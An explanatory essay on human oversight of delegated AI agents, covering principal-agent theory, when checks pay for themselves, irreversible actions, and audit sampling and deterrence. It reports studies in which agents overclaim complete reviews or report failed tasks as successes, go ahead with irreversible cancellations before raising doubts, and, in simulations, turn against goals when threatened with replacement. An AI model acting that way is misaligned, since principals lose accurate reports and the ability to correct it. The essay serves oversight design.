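# Human oversight of delegated autonomous action: what verification requires and when it matters

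## Delegated authority and why it needs checking

To delegate is to give another party a task and the power to carry it out. Patients delegate to physicians, shareholders to managers, and landlords to tenant farmers. In the past few years, people have also begun to delegate to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks on their own, using a web browser, a payment account or other software. Watching every step would take about as long as doing the work, so people who delegate give up seeing everything. Overseeing delegated action therefore means choosing what to check, when to check it, and what evidence to use.

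The basic terms come from economics and law. The *principal* is the person or body that delegates a task and bears its results. The *agent* is the person or AI system that acts on the principal's behalf. *Delegated authority* is the power to act or spend for the principal within stated limits, and *discretion* is the set of choices left to the agent's judgement. Any real delegation includes some discretion. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one person performs a service for another and receives some decision-making authority to do so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that responsibility must be transferred along with authority, which distinguishes delegation from dividing a job into parts.

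Suppose a research group gives an AI agent 10,000 dollars a month to buy computing and data. Each month the agent spends 6,000 dollars on 120 routine purchases of 50 dollars each, such as a block of rented processor time, a small data set or some storage. It spends the other 4,000 dollars on a single contract, such as a licence for a large data set, and the seller gives no refunds. One purchase out of 121 therefore accounts for 40 per cent of the money, and nobody can undo it. The group's instruction to buy what the experiments need and stay within the budget leaves many choices to the agent. Kolt (2026) makes the same point in *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article, with an agent whose user tells it to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail web platform. The instruction does not specify which platform, which customers or which kinds of transaction.

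### What the principal cannot see

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished two gaps in what a principal knows. One is *hidden action*, which is conduct by the agent that the principal cannot see. The principal also cannot infer this conduct with certainty from the result, because the result depends partly on chance. For example, whether a patient recovers does not prove whether the physician was diligent. In the purchasing case, when an experiment fails on processors the agent rented, the group cannot tell from the failure whether the agent chose the wrong processors or the idea was wrong.

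With *hidden information*, the agent acts on something it has observed and the principal has not. The principal may see the act and still not know whether it was the right one. Suppose the purchasing agent compares nine sellers and picks the fourth. The group can see that choice, but to judge it, somebody would have to know what the agent knew about the other eight. Many people hope that a complete recording solves the problem, but a recording can show the principal what the agent did and still leave the principal unable to judge it.

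Jensen and Meckling define *agency cost* as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (safeguards such as a promise to compensate for any damage), and the residual loss, which is the money the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones for the principal. They count budget limits and operating rules as monitoring, so the group's monthly cap already qualifies. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each month staff spend 250 dollars' worth of time on invoices, a guarantee against faulty orders costs 100 dollars, and the agent's choices leave the group 450 dollars worse off than the best choices would have. The agency cost is then 800 dollars, or 8 per cent of the budget. An AI agent owns nothing to pledge, so its provider has to give the guarantee.

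That sum will hardly ever be zero, and a principal who tries to eliminate the residual loss may spend more on checks than the checks save. The group can add up its staff time and the cost of the guarantee, but the 450 dollars of residual loss do not appear on any invoice, so the group will learn of them only if it looks.

### Honest agents need checking too

An agent with no interests of its own may still need checking. Jensen and Meckling start from two parties who each pursue their own interest. Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, worked through the theory assuming instead that agents are honest and dutiful but may be incompetent, and reached essentially the same predictions, with one exception. On this view, effects that people attribute to self-interest may come from the agency relationship itself.

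There is direct evidence that AI agents can misinterpret a request. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to put numbers on a person's preferences, such as how much that person would pay for an item, using examples from flights, apartments and hotels. They then tried to fit each model's answers to a single utility function, or consistent scale of value, but even the best fit left large and persistent inconsistencies. A purchasing agent that relied on such judgements could prefer one data set on Monday and a competing one on Thursday, even without a conflict of interest.

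The parties can also want the same thing but disagree about how the world works. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and the agent have different models of how actions lead to results. A principal who ignores the difference may get a worse outcome or offer a contract that the agent rejects.

Suppose the group's agent makes a routine purchase of 50 dollars of processor time that no experiment uses. The agent's provider may have an arrangement with the seller. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for providers, advertisers and others whose interests may shape what an agent does for its user. Alternatively, the agent may have misjudged how much memory the job needed, or taken "keep capacity available" as an order to buy ahead when the group only wanted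 a warning of shortages. The bank statement would look the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, the group needs the original request, a record of what the agent did with it, and outside evidence such as the seller's usage log. This evidence is largely the same for all three causes, although the remedies differ (change the provider, correct the estimate, rewrite the request). A conflict of interest adds a motive to falsify the account, but the group also needs outside evidence when the agent is honest, because the agent will leave out any mistake it didn't notice.

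### Whether the economic model fits an AI agent

An AI agent may do the same work as a human purchasing officer, but its principal has different means of controlling it. The agent earns no wage in the ordinary sense and has no career to protect, so a bonus or the threat of dismissal has no obvious effect on it. Its operator can copy it and run it again on the same request, which no employer can do with an employee who remembers the first time. A rerun shows what the agent tends to do but does not establish what it did on a particular day. Copies also share faults, so a flaw in the model appears wherever someone runs it.

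Software can also record nearly every step. The stored record, called the *trace*, includes the agent's messages, its tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a shop's checkout) and their results. Human buyers leave no comparable record, but a trace can take a long time to read. If each routine purchase leaves 2,000 words of trace, the month's record is 240,000 words long and takes about 17 hours to read, while the agent might place all the orders in an afternoon.

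The trace is also incomplete. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point to several sources of private information in AI systems. An agent works from a context window, the text it can take in at one time, and the principal has usually not read it. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, can be inspected in principle but are very hard to interpret. The principal often does not see the reasoning that led to a decision, and the model may have composed its explanation after the decision.

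Rauba and colleagues conclude that the economic model applies directly, both when people delegate to language models and when one language model delegates to another. Their argument requires both information gaps and an agent whose goals can diverge from the principal's. As evidence of such divergence, they cite simulations in which models under threat of replacement turned against their assigned goals. Under these two conditions, the standard remedy is a contract that ties reward to results, which they illustrate with a human miner. A find is worth 2,000 dollars to the mine's owner and a poor result 500. Hard work raises the chance of a find from one third to two thirds, but the owner cannot observe it. On a flat wage, set to zero in this simplified example, the miner shirks and the owner can expect 1,000 dollars. A bonus of 100 dollars for a find is enough to persuade the miner to work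 hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about 1,433 dollars.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) extends this logic to an AI agent that chooses which model to run and how many tokens (small units of text) to use on a task. The contract pays the agent a fixed share of the value it produces, and when that share crosses a certain threshold, the agent's best choice switches from one model to another. The study fitted its equations to six pairs of open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge problems, and simple learning algorithms in the roles of principal and agent settled close to the predicted contracts. However, those algorithms are built to seek their payoff, and it is disputed whether a deployed language model does the same. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends the assumption that an AI agent maximises the user's payment minus the cost of the work, but concedes that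 the assumption rests partly on conflating agents with their providers.

Kolt objects most clearly. Pay-for-performance relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. A developer could build it in, but that would create the conflict the contract was supposed to prevent. Incentives also address motivation, while the problem with AI agents is often competence. Tomašev and colleagues similarly hold that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and go wrong because somebody specified the objective badly or because the system found a loophole in it. They expect this to change once agents act on behalf of many users and organisations.

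It is also uncertain whether language models have the stable preferences that a contract would rely on. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as an open research question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking of outcomes to the choices of seven models in each of four domains, and the rankings predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average. By that measure the preferences look coherent. Yet the paper concludes that they do not turn into incentives, since how highly a model ranks an outcome is a poor guide to whether that outcome will motivate it.

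An experiment on personal agents supports the same conclusion. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks with checkable answers, for a total of 240 runs. Incentive language in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the agent's computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su is sympathetic to the economic model and argues that an incentive is real only if the agent's behaviour depends on it. But the gain shows mainly that extra resources help, and is weak evidence that the agent wanted them.

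Even among people, contracts alone were never enough. Arrow observed that physicians' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers, although the theory suggests they should, and that ethics, training and reputation fill much of the gap. For AI agents, the nearest counterpart is training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that a principal can fine-tune a small model to have a chosen attitude to risk, then confirm the result on new choices. For a target of 0.0045 on the study's scale of risk aversion, the later estimate was 0.00456. However, the study used a narrow portfolio problem, and a research group's wishes about data and processors will not reduce to one number. Contracts still work with providers, which are firms with ordinary commercial interests. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes work on payment schemes for when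 a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model for the one the customer expects.

These objections apply mostly to the half of the theory that deals with rewards. The information gaps remain whether or not the agent wants anything. If anything, the objections make checking more important, because a principal who cannot rely on a bonus to make the agent careful has to check whether it was.

### Watching, and being able to check

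*Continuous transparency* always shows the principal what the agent is doing. *Verification on demand* lets the principal check any past action, at any time, against evidence the agent does not control. The two are easily confused. Tomašev and colleagues classify monitoring by timing, as continuous, periodic or event-triggered, but verification on demand also depends on who controls the evidence.

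The research group could have live monitoring without records, or the reverse. Suppose a screen in the laboratory shows the agent's browser live, but nothing records it. Anyone in the room can follow each order as the agent places it, but if somebody asks in May whether a data set bought in March ever arrived, the group has only people's memories to go on. Now suppose there is no screen, but the bank and the sellers send statements and delivery logs to an archive that the agent cannot alter. Even if nobody has looked at the archive for weeks, a researcher can answer the same question in ten minutes by checking the payment and the download log. However, the archive could not have stopped the agent from signing the 4,000-dollar contract, whereas somebody watching the screen might have.

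### What a check can answer

A check can show whether the principal authorised the act, whether the agent did what it reported, or whether the act was a good use of the resources. People often mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another.

Suppose the agent reports that it has licensed 50,000 medical images for 4,000 dollars. Whether it had the authority depends on the *mandate*, the record of what the group authorised it to do, and on how one interprets that record. An agent can usually use its powers for more than the principal intended. For example, a payment account that can buy medical images can buy almost anything. The group can check whether the report is true by examining the seller's invoice and the files themselves. To judge whether the images were worth the money, the group also needs a *baseline*, an estimate of what the same 4,000 dollars would have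 achieved in another use, and somebody who understands the research well enough to make that estimate.

A purchase can be authorised, accurately reported or good value without being all three. The licence may fall within the mandate and match the report exactly, yet duplicate a collection that a public archive gives away. It may be an excellent bargain from a seller whom the group had told the agent to avoid. Or it may be good value even though the files hold 30,000 images where the agent reported 50,000. With the routine purchases, waste may also show only in the total. Each of the 120 orders can be within the limits, truthfully reported and sensible on the day, while a good part of the 6,000 dollars goes on capacity that the group never uses.

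## When a single check is worth its cost

Every check costs money, but a check saves money only when it finds an error that somebody can still act on. Suppose a member of the research group spends 15 minutes, worth $10, comparing one order with the original request and asking the seller exactly what the money buys. Suppose also that 4 per cent of the agent's purchases give the group nothing useful, and that the check finds four out of five of these errors. These figures are invented, but the reasoning works with any others.

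Let *p* be the chance of an error, *q* the chance that the check finds it, *L* the loss that the group can still avoid once it knows, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the group expects to lose *p* × *L*. With a check, it pays *c* and suffers the loss only when an error slips through, which happens with probability *p* × (1 − *q*). The check therefore lowers the expected cost when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

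For a routine purchase, *L* is at most 50 dollars, so the check is worth at most 0.04 × 0.8 × 50 = 1.60 dollars. That is less than the 10 dollars it costs, so the group should skip it. Checking all 120 routine purchases would cost 1,200 dollars a month and save at most 192. For the non-refundable contract, the same check is worth 0.04 × 0.8 × 4,000 = 128 dollars before anyone signs. After signing, it can no longer correct anything, though the prospect of a later check may still influence some agents. The check breaks even on a purchase of 312.50 dollars.

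Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar threshold for delegation as a whole. Below what they call a "complexity floor", negotiating terms and verifying the result would take more resources than the task is worth, so they would allow short, predictable, low-stakes tasks to be delegated without these safeguards.

### A check has to be able to change the decision

The loss a check can avoid is easy to overestimate. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago. Before posting routine documents, the agent should use the address without checking it, because a check would cost more than a mistake. Before shipping a valuable item, it should confirm the address, and decline to ship if it can't. The agent knows the same amount about the address in both cases, so a score for how reliable the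 memory looks is not enough to decide whether to check.

They also show that a check has no value if the action is already fixed, a point they credit to Howard (1966). If the group will sign the contract whatever the check shows, it expects to lose 160 dollars (4 per cent of 4,000) with or without the check, and the check costs another 10 dollars.

The figure of 128 dollars also depends on the check never raising a false alarm. Suppose instead that it correctly classifies 80 per cent of bad contracts and 80 per cent of good ones. Of 1,000 contracts, 40 are bad and the check flags 32 of them, but it also flags 192 of the 960 good ones, so six out of seven alarms are false. Whether the group should act on an alarm depends on the cost of turning down a contract. If that cost is 300 dollars in lost time, the group should turn down flagged contracts, because each carries an expected loss of 571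 dollars. The check is then worth about 61 dollars rather than 128. If the cost is 1,000 dollars, the group should sign even flagged contracts, so the check is worth nothing.

If walking away costs $300, a check is worthwhile under Wang and colleagues' formulas only when the possible loss is between about $2,400 and $27,900. Below that range, the group should sign without checking. Above it, the group should walk away without checking, because about one in a hundred contracts that pass the check is still bad, and with losses that large, the remaining risk leaves too little to gain from checking.

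A gate built on this reasoning decides which facts to check again before an agent takes an action with outside consequences. On a benchmark of simulated tool use, the gate cut the cost of verification by 33.9 per cent compared with a fixed policy that had the same information, while still approving every safe action and no harmful one. On a second benchmark, a simpler version saved 21.3 per cent, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks.

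### Cheap checks and good checks

For some purchases, the group can replace the 10-dollar check with a program that tests whether the price is under the limit and the seller is on an approved list. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a check run as code takes microseconds, while a judgement by an AI model takes seconds and uses paid tokens. If the program finds errors as often as the staff member does, it is worth running on 50-dollar purchases as long as each check costs less than 1.60 dollars.

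But a program can't decide whether an experiment needs the processor time. The paper's example is a rule that gives a firm three business days to report any material conflict of interest. A program can count the days, but somebody has to judge which conflicts are serious enough to be material. A program that clears every disclosure mentioning a conflict certifies disclosures that nobody has assessed.

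How many errors a check catches is harder to find out than what it costs. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI verifiers each assessed 24 files of evidence about a computer network. The researchers had planted a visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot, in every file, and both verifiers accepted all 24. A small rule-based checker rejected all 24, but the researchers had written it for those kinds of defect, and it would miss others.

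*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested AI judges on customer-service tasks, some of which the agent had failed but reported as done. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while simple statistical classifiers reached 0.83. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. If *q* is close to zero, even a free check of the 4,000-dollar contract is worth almost nothing, and it does harm if the group relies on it.

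A more thorough check is worth buying only if the benefit it adds exceeds its extra cost. Suppose a data specialist charges 40 dollars and finds 95 per cent of errors. On the contract, this check is worth 152 dollars, far more than its price, but it adds only 24 dollars of benefit over the 10-dollar check and costs 30 dollars more, so the group should stay with the cheaper one. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this rule for chains of AI agents, with the qualification that checking an agent's inputs cannot catch errors the agent later makes itself. If most bad purchases come from the agent's own choices, even a perfect check of the price lists it works from will save little.

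### Before an irreversible act, after a reversible one

Checking the contract has no value once it is signed, even though the chance of an error and the quality of the check stay the same. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them. Reading a file changes nothing in the outside world. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the traveller can cancel for a fee. A settled payment is irreversible. Once the agent has acted, a more capable model cannot reduce what it takes to undo the action. People can reduce it beforehand by changing the tools or leaving irreversible steps until last.

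The group can sometimes pay to move a purchase from one class to another. If the seller allowed cancellation within two weeks for a 500-dollar fee, an error found in that time would cost 500 dollars instead of 4,000. The same check, done after signing, would then be worth 112 dollars.

For reversible purchases, a later check is often better because the group can inspect the data set itself instead of the seller's description, and the agent doesn't have to wait for approval. With a full refund, the avoidable loss is the same before and after the purchase, so the later check is better if it finds more errors or costs less. Before signing a non-refundable contract, the group has only poorer evidence, perhaps a sample of the images. A check at that point is still worth 80 dollars even if it finds only half the errors, because even a perfect check the next day couldn't recover the money.

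The loss can also exceed the price. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an early irreversible act limits later corrections, so the loss includes everything that follows from it. If the group would then spend 3,000 dollars of processor time on the wrong images, 7,000 dollars are at stake and the check before signing is worth 224 dollars.

AI agents often notice a problem only after they have acted. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in a single detail, so the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and 13 of the 17 stayed below 50 per cent. In one example, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Agents cancelled the flight, then found no suitable seat, and reported the problem only after the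 user had lost the original booking.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found the same sequence. In one test of the model Qwen3.5-27B, the agent went ahead with an irreversible cancellation although a second record also matched. In 63 per cent of the runs where it did so, its final message mentioned the other match, but by then the cancellation had gone through. A principal who relies on the agent to raise doubts may therefore hear about them too late.

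Software can block an irreversible action until someone has checked it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. It added a gate that withheld destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, which cut over-correction by about 72 per cent. The agents still confessed to mistakes they hadn't made, but fewer of those confessions led to damage.

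The placement of checks also matters in ordinary work. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent resolved 76.6 per cent of its tasks when checks came in its closing phase and covered 4 per cent of its steps, and 75.0 per cent when they came every five steps and covered 21 per cent. The 1.6-point difference is small, but checking in the closing phase took about a fifth as many checks.

A principal can check every irreversible act if such acts are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents running on the company's models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are rough because one of the company's own models classified each call in isolation. They are also percentages of actions, not of money spent. The research group's single contract is also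 0.8 per cent of its purchases, but it takes 40 per cent of the budget.

### Errors that repeat until somebody finds them

Checking a routine purchase is worth 1.60 dollars if each error is independent of the others. But an AI agent that misjudges how much memory a job needs will probably misjudge it again on the next order. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the agent starts the month with a fault that makes every routine purchase useless. At four purchases a day, the fault would cost 200 dollars a day, 1,400 dollars in a week and 6,000 dollars in a 30-day month.

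A check just after the first order can still stop the other 119, which cost 5,950 dollars, so it is worth about 190 dollars. Each order that goes through lowers its value by 1.60 dollars, so the check is worth 96 dollars halfway through the month and nothing after the last order. Detection delay therefore reduces the value of a check gradually for a series of small purchases, whereas signing the contract removes it at once. It makes sense to check the first order of a new kind, or the first after a change of model or instructions, even if that order is far too small to justify a check by itself.

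Errors can also build on one another. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* models a chain in which each step works from the output of the step before. Suppose each step has a 4 per cent chance of introducing a new error. Without checks, practically every output is wrong in the long run. By the paper's formula, a check that finds 20 per cent of inherited errors keeps the share of wrong outputs at about 17 per cent, and one that finds 80 per cent keeps it at about 5 per cent. Even a mediocre check can be worth a lot in such a chain, provided it runs at every step.

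### Checking only when the agent reports a bad result

The group could avoid most of this work if the agent reported its own failures, checking purchases only when it reported a problem. The well-known economic argument for this arrangement is called *costly state verification*.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers two parties to a venture, such as an investor and the owner of a firm. Only the owner knows what the venture earned. An audit reveals the true figure, but it costs money. The two parties agree in advance which results call for an audit and how much the owner pays in each case. Once the result is in, the owner decides whether to ask for the audit.

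Without an audit, the owner has to pay a fixed sum, because if the payment depended on earnings, the owner would always claim whatever figure led to the lowest payment. The payment after an audit, plus the cost of the audit, must come to less than that fixed sum, or the owner would never ask for one. Suppose the fixed sum is 100 dollars and an audit costs 10. An owner who earned 150 dollars pays the 100 without an audit. An owner who earned 60 asks for an audit, pays the 10 for it and then pays 45. The owner who earned 150 can't get the lower payment by claiming to have earned 60, because the audit would reveal the actual earnings.

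Townsend proved that, under these and some more technical assumptions, the best contract requires an audit only when the result is below a certain level. An audit makes it possible to reduce the payment, and an owner who dislikes risk values the reduction most when earnings are low. After a good result the owner pays the fixed sum anyway, so an audit would cost 10 dollars and change nothing. Ordinary debt works this way, since the lender investigates only when the borrower defaults. So does insurance with a deductible, since the policyholder makes no claim for small losses. Townsend also showed that auditing bad reports only some of the time can be better still, which he considered a serious limitation of his proof.

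An AI agent breaks several of these assumptions. The owner of the firm asks for an audit because it lowers the payment. The purchasing agent owes no payment, so it has nothing to gain by reporting a failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on twelve models by asking them to review sets of files, each small enough for the models to take in at once. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent read no distinctive line from at least one file. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. A principal who checked only when the agent admitted a gap would have examined 152 of the 774 incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

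The owner also knows what the project earned, whereas an AI agent may not detect that it has failed. Advani found that agents in simulated airline and retail service claimed success in 45 to 48 per cent of the tasks they failed, but the study did not establish whether the agents had detected those failures. In simulated telecom support, where a separate simulated user could verify the result, the share was 3 per cent. One such setting cannot prove that the user's ability to check caused the lower share, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the agent report bad results.

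Townsend also assumed a perfect audit, but the two AI verifiers accepted every defective file. He left the timing of audits out of the model. His audit comes after the result and determines how to divide the money that still exists. If the agent signs a useless $4,000 contract and reports it promptly and honestly, the audit will confirm the loss but recover none of it.

For small purchases, the group can apply the same principle but get evidence of bad results from a source other than the agent. For example, the seller's log might show that nobody has downloaded a data set two weeks after the agent bought it. The group can then investigate only the purchases with such a signal.

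### When the person who checks has other interests

So far the group has decided whether to check, and has borne both the effort of checking and the loss from any error. Institutions often leave the decision to an employee, who does the checking but bears only part of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models such a worker, who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and check the output, or delegate it without checking.

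Let *h* be the chance that the worker does the task correctly, *a* the chance that the AI does, *d* the share of tasks the worker delegates, and *q*, as before, the chance that a check finds an error. When the worker finds an error, he or she redoes the task. The overall chance of success is then

(1 − *d*) × *h* + *d* × *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*) × *q* × *h*

The last term covers AI errors that the worker finds and corrects. In the paper's illustration, the human is right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, so delegating everything without checking lowers success from 75 to 65 per cent. With checking, success is 0.65 + 0.2625 × *q*, where *q* is the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches. The worker must catch about 38 per cent of them to get back to 75 per cent success. At 80 per cent detection, success rises to 86 per cent. The formula leaves out false alarms, in which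 the worker rejects a correct output and redoes it badly, so the actual break-even point may be higher.

The worker, however, weighs success against effort. In the illustration, a success adds 8 units to the worker's payoff and a failure subtracts 6. Doing the task by hand subtracts up to 5 units, depending on the worker's efficiency, and the AI's work subtracts nothing. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small change in ability can therefore switch the worker from one to the other.

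Huang and colleagues rate a worker's checking ability from 0 to 1. By their equations, when doing a task by hand costs 1 unit, a worker with an ability of 0.35 does every task by hand, while one with an ability of 0.36 delegates every task and puts about three quarters of the maximum effort into checking. Workers who are very poor at checking don't find it worth the effort, so they switch from manual work straight to blind delegation once manual work costs more than 1.4 units. The change from blind to checked delegation is gradual, with checking effort rising from zero as ability improves.

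The worker's best choice can be a bad one for the institution. Suppose manual work takes a poor checker 1.5 units of effort. Blind delegation then raises the worker's payoff from 3.0 to 3.1. The institution gains 14 units from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and counts only 30 per cent of the worker's effort against its own payoff, which falls from 7.05 to 4.9. The institution loses more than twenty times what the worker gains, even though the worker has not misjudged the AI or broken a rule.

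Improving the worker's ability or the AI's reliability can lower the success rate. The worker with an ability of 0.36 catches about 35 per cent of the AI's errors, slightly too few to maintain the success rate, which falls from 75 to about 74 per cent when this worker starts to delegate. If the AI's reliability rises from 65 to 70 per cent, a poor checker whose manual work costs 1 unit will switch from doing the task to delegating it without checking, and success will fall from 75 to 70 per cent.

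One remedy Huang and colleagues examine is to reward checking directly. In their illustration, a small reward for each unit of effort widens the range of workers who check and shrinks the range in which delegation harms the institution. But the institution has to be able to see the effort. If a staff member in the research group approves the agent's contracts, the approval looks the same whether or not anyone has read them. The group would need a record of what the staff member compared, or which files they opened.

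These results all come from a model, and Huang and colleagues chose the numbers to make the thresholds easy to see. When they add a small penalty that grows with the share delegated, the jumps become gradual changes, but the same kinds of behaviour remain. They also apply the model to one clinician from a chest X-ray data set, as an illustration rather than a test. Over 38 cases, the clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 findings in 44.7 per cent of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8 per cent. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 39.5 per cent and took about a third less time. According to the model, this clinician caught about 9 per cent of the AI's errors but needed to catch about 28 per cent to break even. However, the difference between 36.8 and 39.5 per cent is a single case, and the 9 per cent estimate depends entirely on it.

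## How often to audit, and whether the prospect changes behaviour

The rule for single checks implies that the research group should leave all 120 routine purchases unchecked, but applying it requires a known error rate. A group that never checks cannot tell whether 4 per cent or 14 per cent of its purchases are useless. An *audit* is a check of past actions against records and independent evidence. The group can estimate how the agent behaves on all its purchases by auditing a random sample of them.

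Random audits can also discourage misuse, because someone who expects a check may decide that cheating isn't worth the risk. Deterring an agent takes a different number of audits than learning what it does. Sampling can show what any agent did if it left a record, but audits deter only an agent that expects them and cares about the consequences.

### Sampling to learn how the agent behaves

If a share *f* of all purchases is faulty, one random check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a sound purchase, and *n* checks have a chance of (1 − *f*)ⁿ of all doing so. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fault, the group needs (1 − *f*)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which means

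*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

For a fault rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 checks. It assumes a very large number of purchases and a check that never misses a fault. If the check finds only four faults in five, the detectable fault rate is 4 per cent and the group needs 74 checks.

With only 120 purchases in a month, the group needs fewer checks, because each purchase it finds to be sound raises the chance that the next one it draws is faulty. If 6 of the 120 are faulty, 46 checks have a 5.1 per cent chance of missing all six and 47 have a 4.7 per cent chance, so 47 are enough to be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one. If just one purchase is faulty, the chance of finding it equals the share of purchases checked. Reaching 95 per cent then takes 114 checks, so the group might as well check all 120.

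A clean sample is also weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If 59 checks in a large population find no faults, the fault rate is probably below 5 per cent, since a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. To say the same of a 1 per cent rate, the group needs 299 clean checks. For 0.1 per cent it needs 2,995, which is about two years of routine purchases. Finding faults still leaves the rate uncertain. Two faults in 47 checks are compatible with anything from 2 to 14 faulty purchases among the 120.

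At 10 dollars each, 47 checks cost 470 dollars, while six useless purchases waste only 300, so the sample costs more than it could save in a single month. It is worth the money if the faults have a common cause that somebody can correct, because the correction then saves 300 dollars every month. The group can also spread the checks over several months, which lowers the monthly bill but delays detection. Ten checks a month have a 41 per cent chance of finding a fault in the first month and a 96 per cent chance of finding one within six months. By the end of those six months, the group has paid 1,800 dollars for 36 useless purchases.

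A random sample would probably miss the 4,000-dollar contract. If the group draws 47 of all 121 purchases, the contract is among them only 39 per cent of the time. The same problem applies to any rare and costly mistake. Suppose one order in a thousand exposes the group's payment account to a fraudulent seller. Most months contain no such order, and a sample of 47 will usually miss one when it does occur. Sampling can find faults that are common enough to recur, but rare and costly ones require spending limits and checks before a purchase is made. The group should therefore sample only from the small purchases.

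### Who chooses what to audit

Relying on the agent to point out doubtful purchases can go wrong, although it seems less wasteful than drawing purchases at random. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem in a setting where a language model answers a question and then reports how much each part of the input influenced the answer. A verifier tests the report by changing one part at a time and checking whether the answer changes. Each test costs money, so the natural policy is to concentrate on the parts that the model called important.

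The model is then penalised for reporting accurately. Suppose changing one part alters the answer half the time, and the model truthfully reports 0.5. The verifier tries only three changes, so its estimate will miss the true figure. The scoring rule penalises the model by the squared difference, which averages 0.083 even though the report is exactly right. If the model reports zero for everything, the verifier tests nothing and the model incurs no penalty. Adding a bonus for each part the model reports would instead reward it for listing parts that had no influence.

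Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the chance of an audit does not depend on the report. The verifier can still direct most of its tests at whatever the model calls important, as long as every part keeps some minimum chance of being tested. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs to five commercial models, the models almost always switched between hiding and truthful reporting as the audit policy changed.

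For the purchasing agent, a mixture might mean twelve audits a month, eight of orders the agent marked as uncertain and four of orders chosen at random from all 120. An unmarked order then still has about a one in thirty chance of being audited. The random audits are also useful even if the agent has no incentive to hide anything, because only they can reveal faults the agent did not notice.

### How many audits it takes to deter

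Consider the firm that provides the purchasing agent. It could earn 200 dollars a month by steering the group's routine orders towards a seller that pays it a commission. Let *g* be this gain, *a* the probability that the group audits the month, *d* the chance that an audit detects the steering, and *F* the penalty the provider pays on top of handing back the gain. Detection has a probability of *a* × *d*, so the provider can expect

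(1 − *a* × *d*) × *g* − *a* × *d* × *F*

from misuse. Honest conduct brings it nothing extra. Misuse stops paying when this expression falls to zero, and that happens when

*a* = *g* / (*d* × (*g* + *F*))

With a penalty of 800 dollars and a detection chance of 0.8, the required audit rate is 200 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 25 per cent, so the group needs to audit about one month in four.

The quality of the audit matters as much as its frequency. If the audit detects steering only 40 per cent of the time, the group has to audit every second month. If it detects less than 20 per cent, even monthly audits will not deter steering, and the group would do better to improve the audit or raise the penalty. A penalty of 3,800 dollars would cut the necessary audits to about one month in sixteen. Under the formula, an enormous penalty would make hardly any audits necessary, but a provider may be unable to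 pay it, and an auditor who makes a mistake would impose it on an honest firm.

The audits should also be random. If the group audits every fourth month on a fixed schedule, the provider can steer orders in the other three, and the group deters almost nothing while paying for as many audits as it would under a random schedule. A fixed size threshold has the same weakness, because if the group audits every order above 100 dollars, misuse will move to smaller orders.

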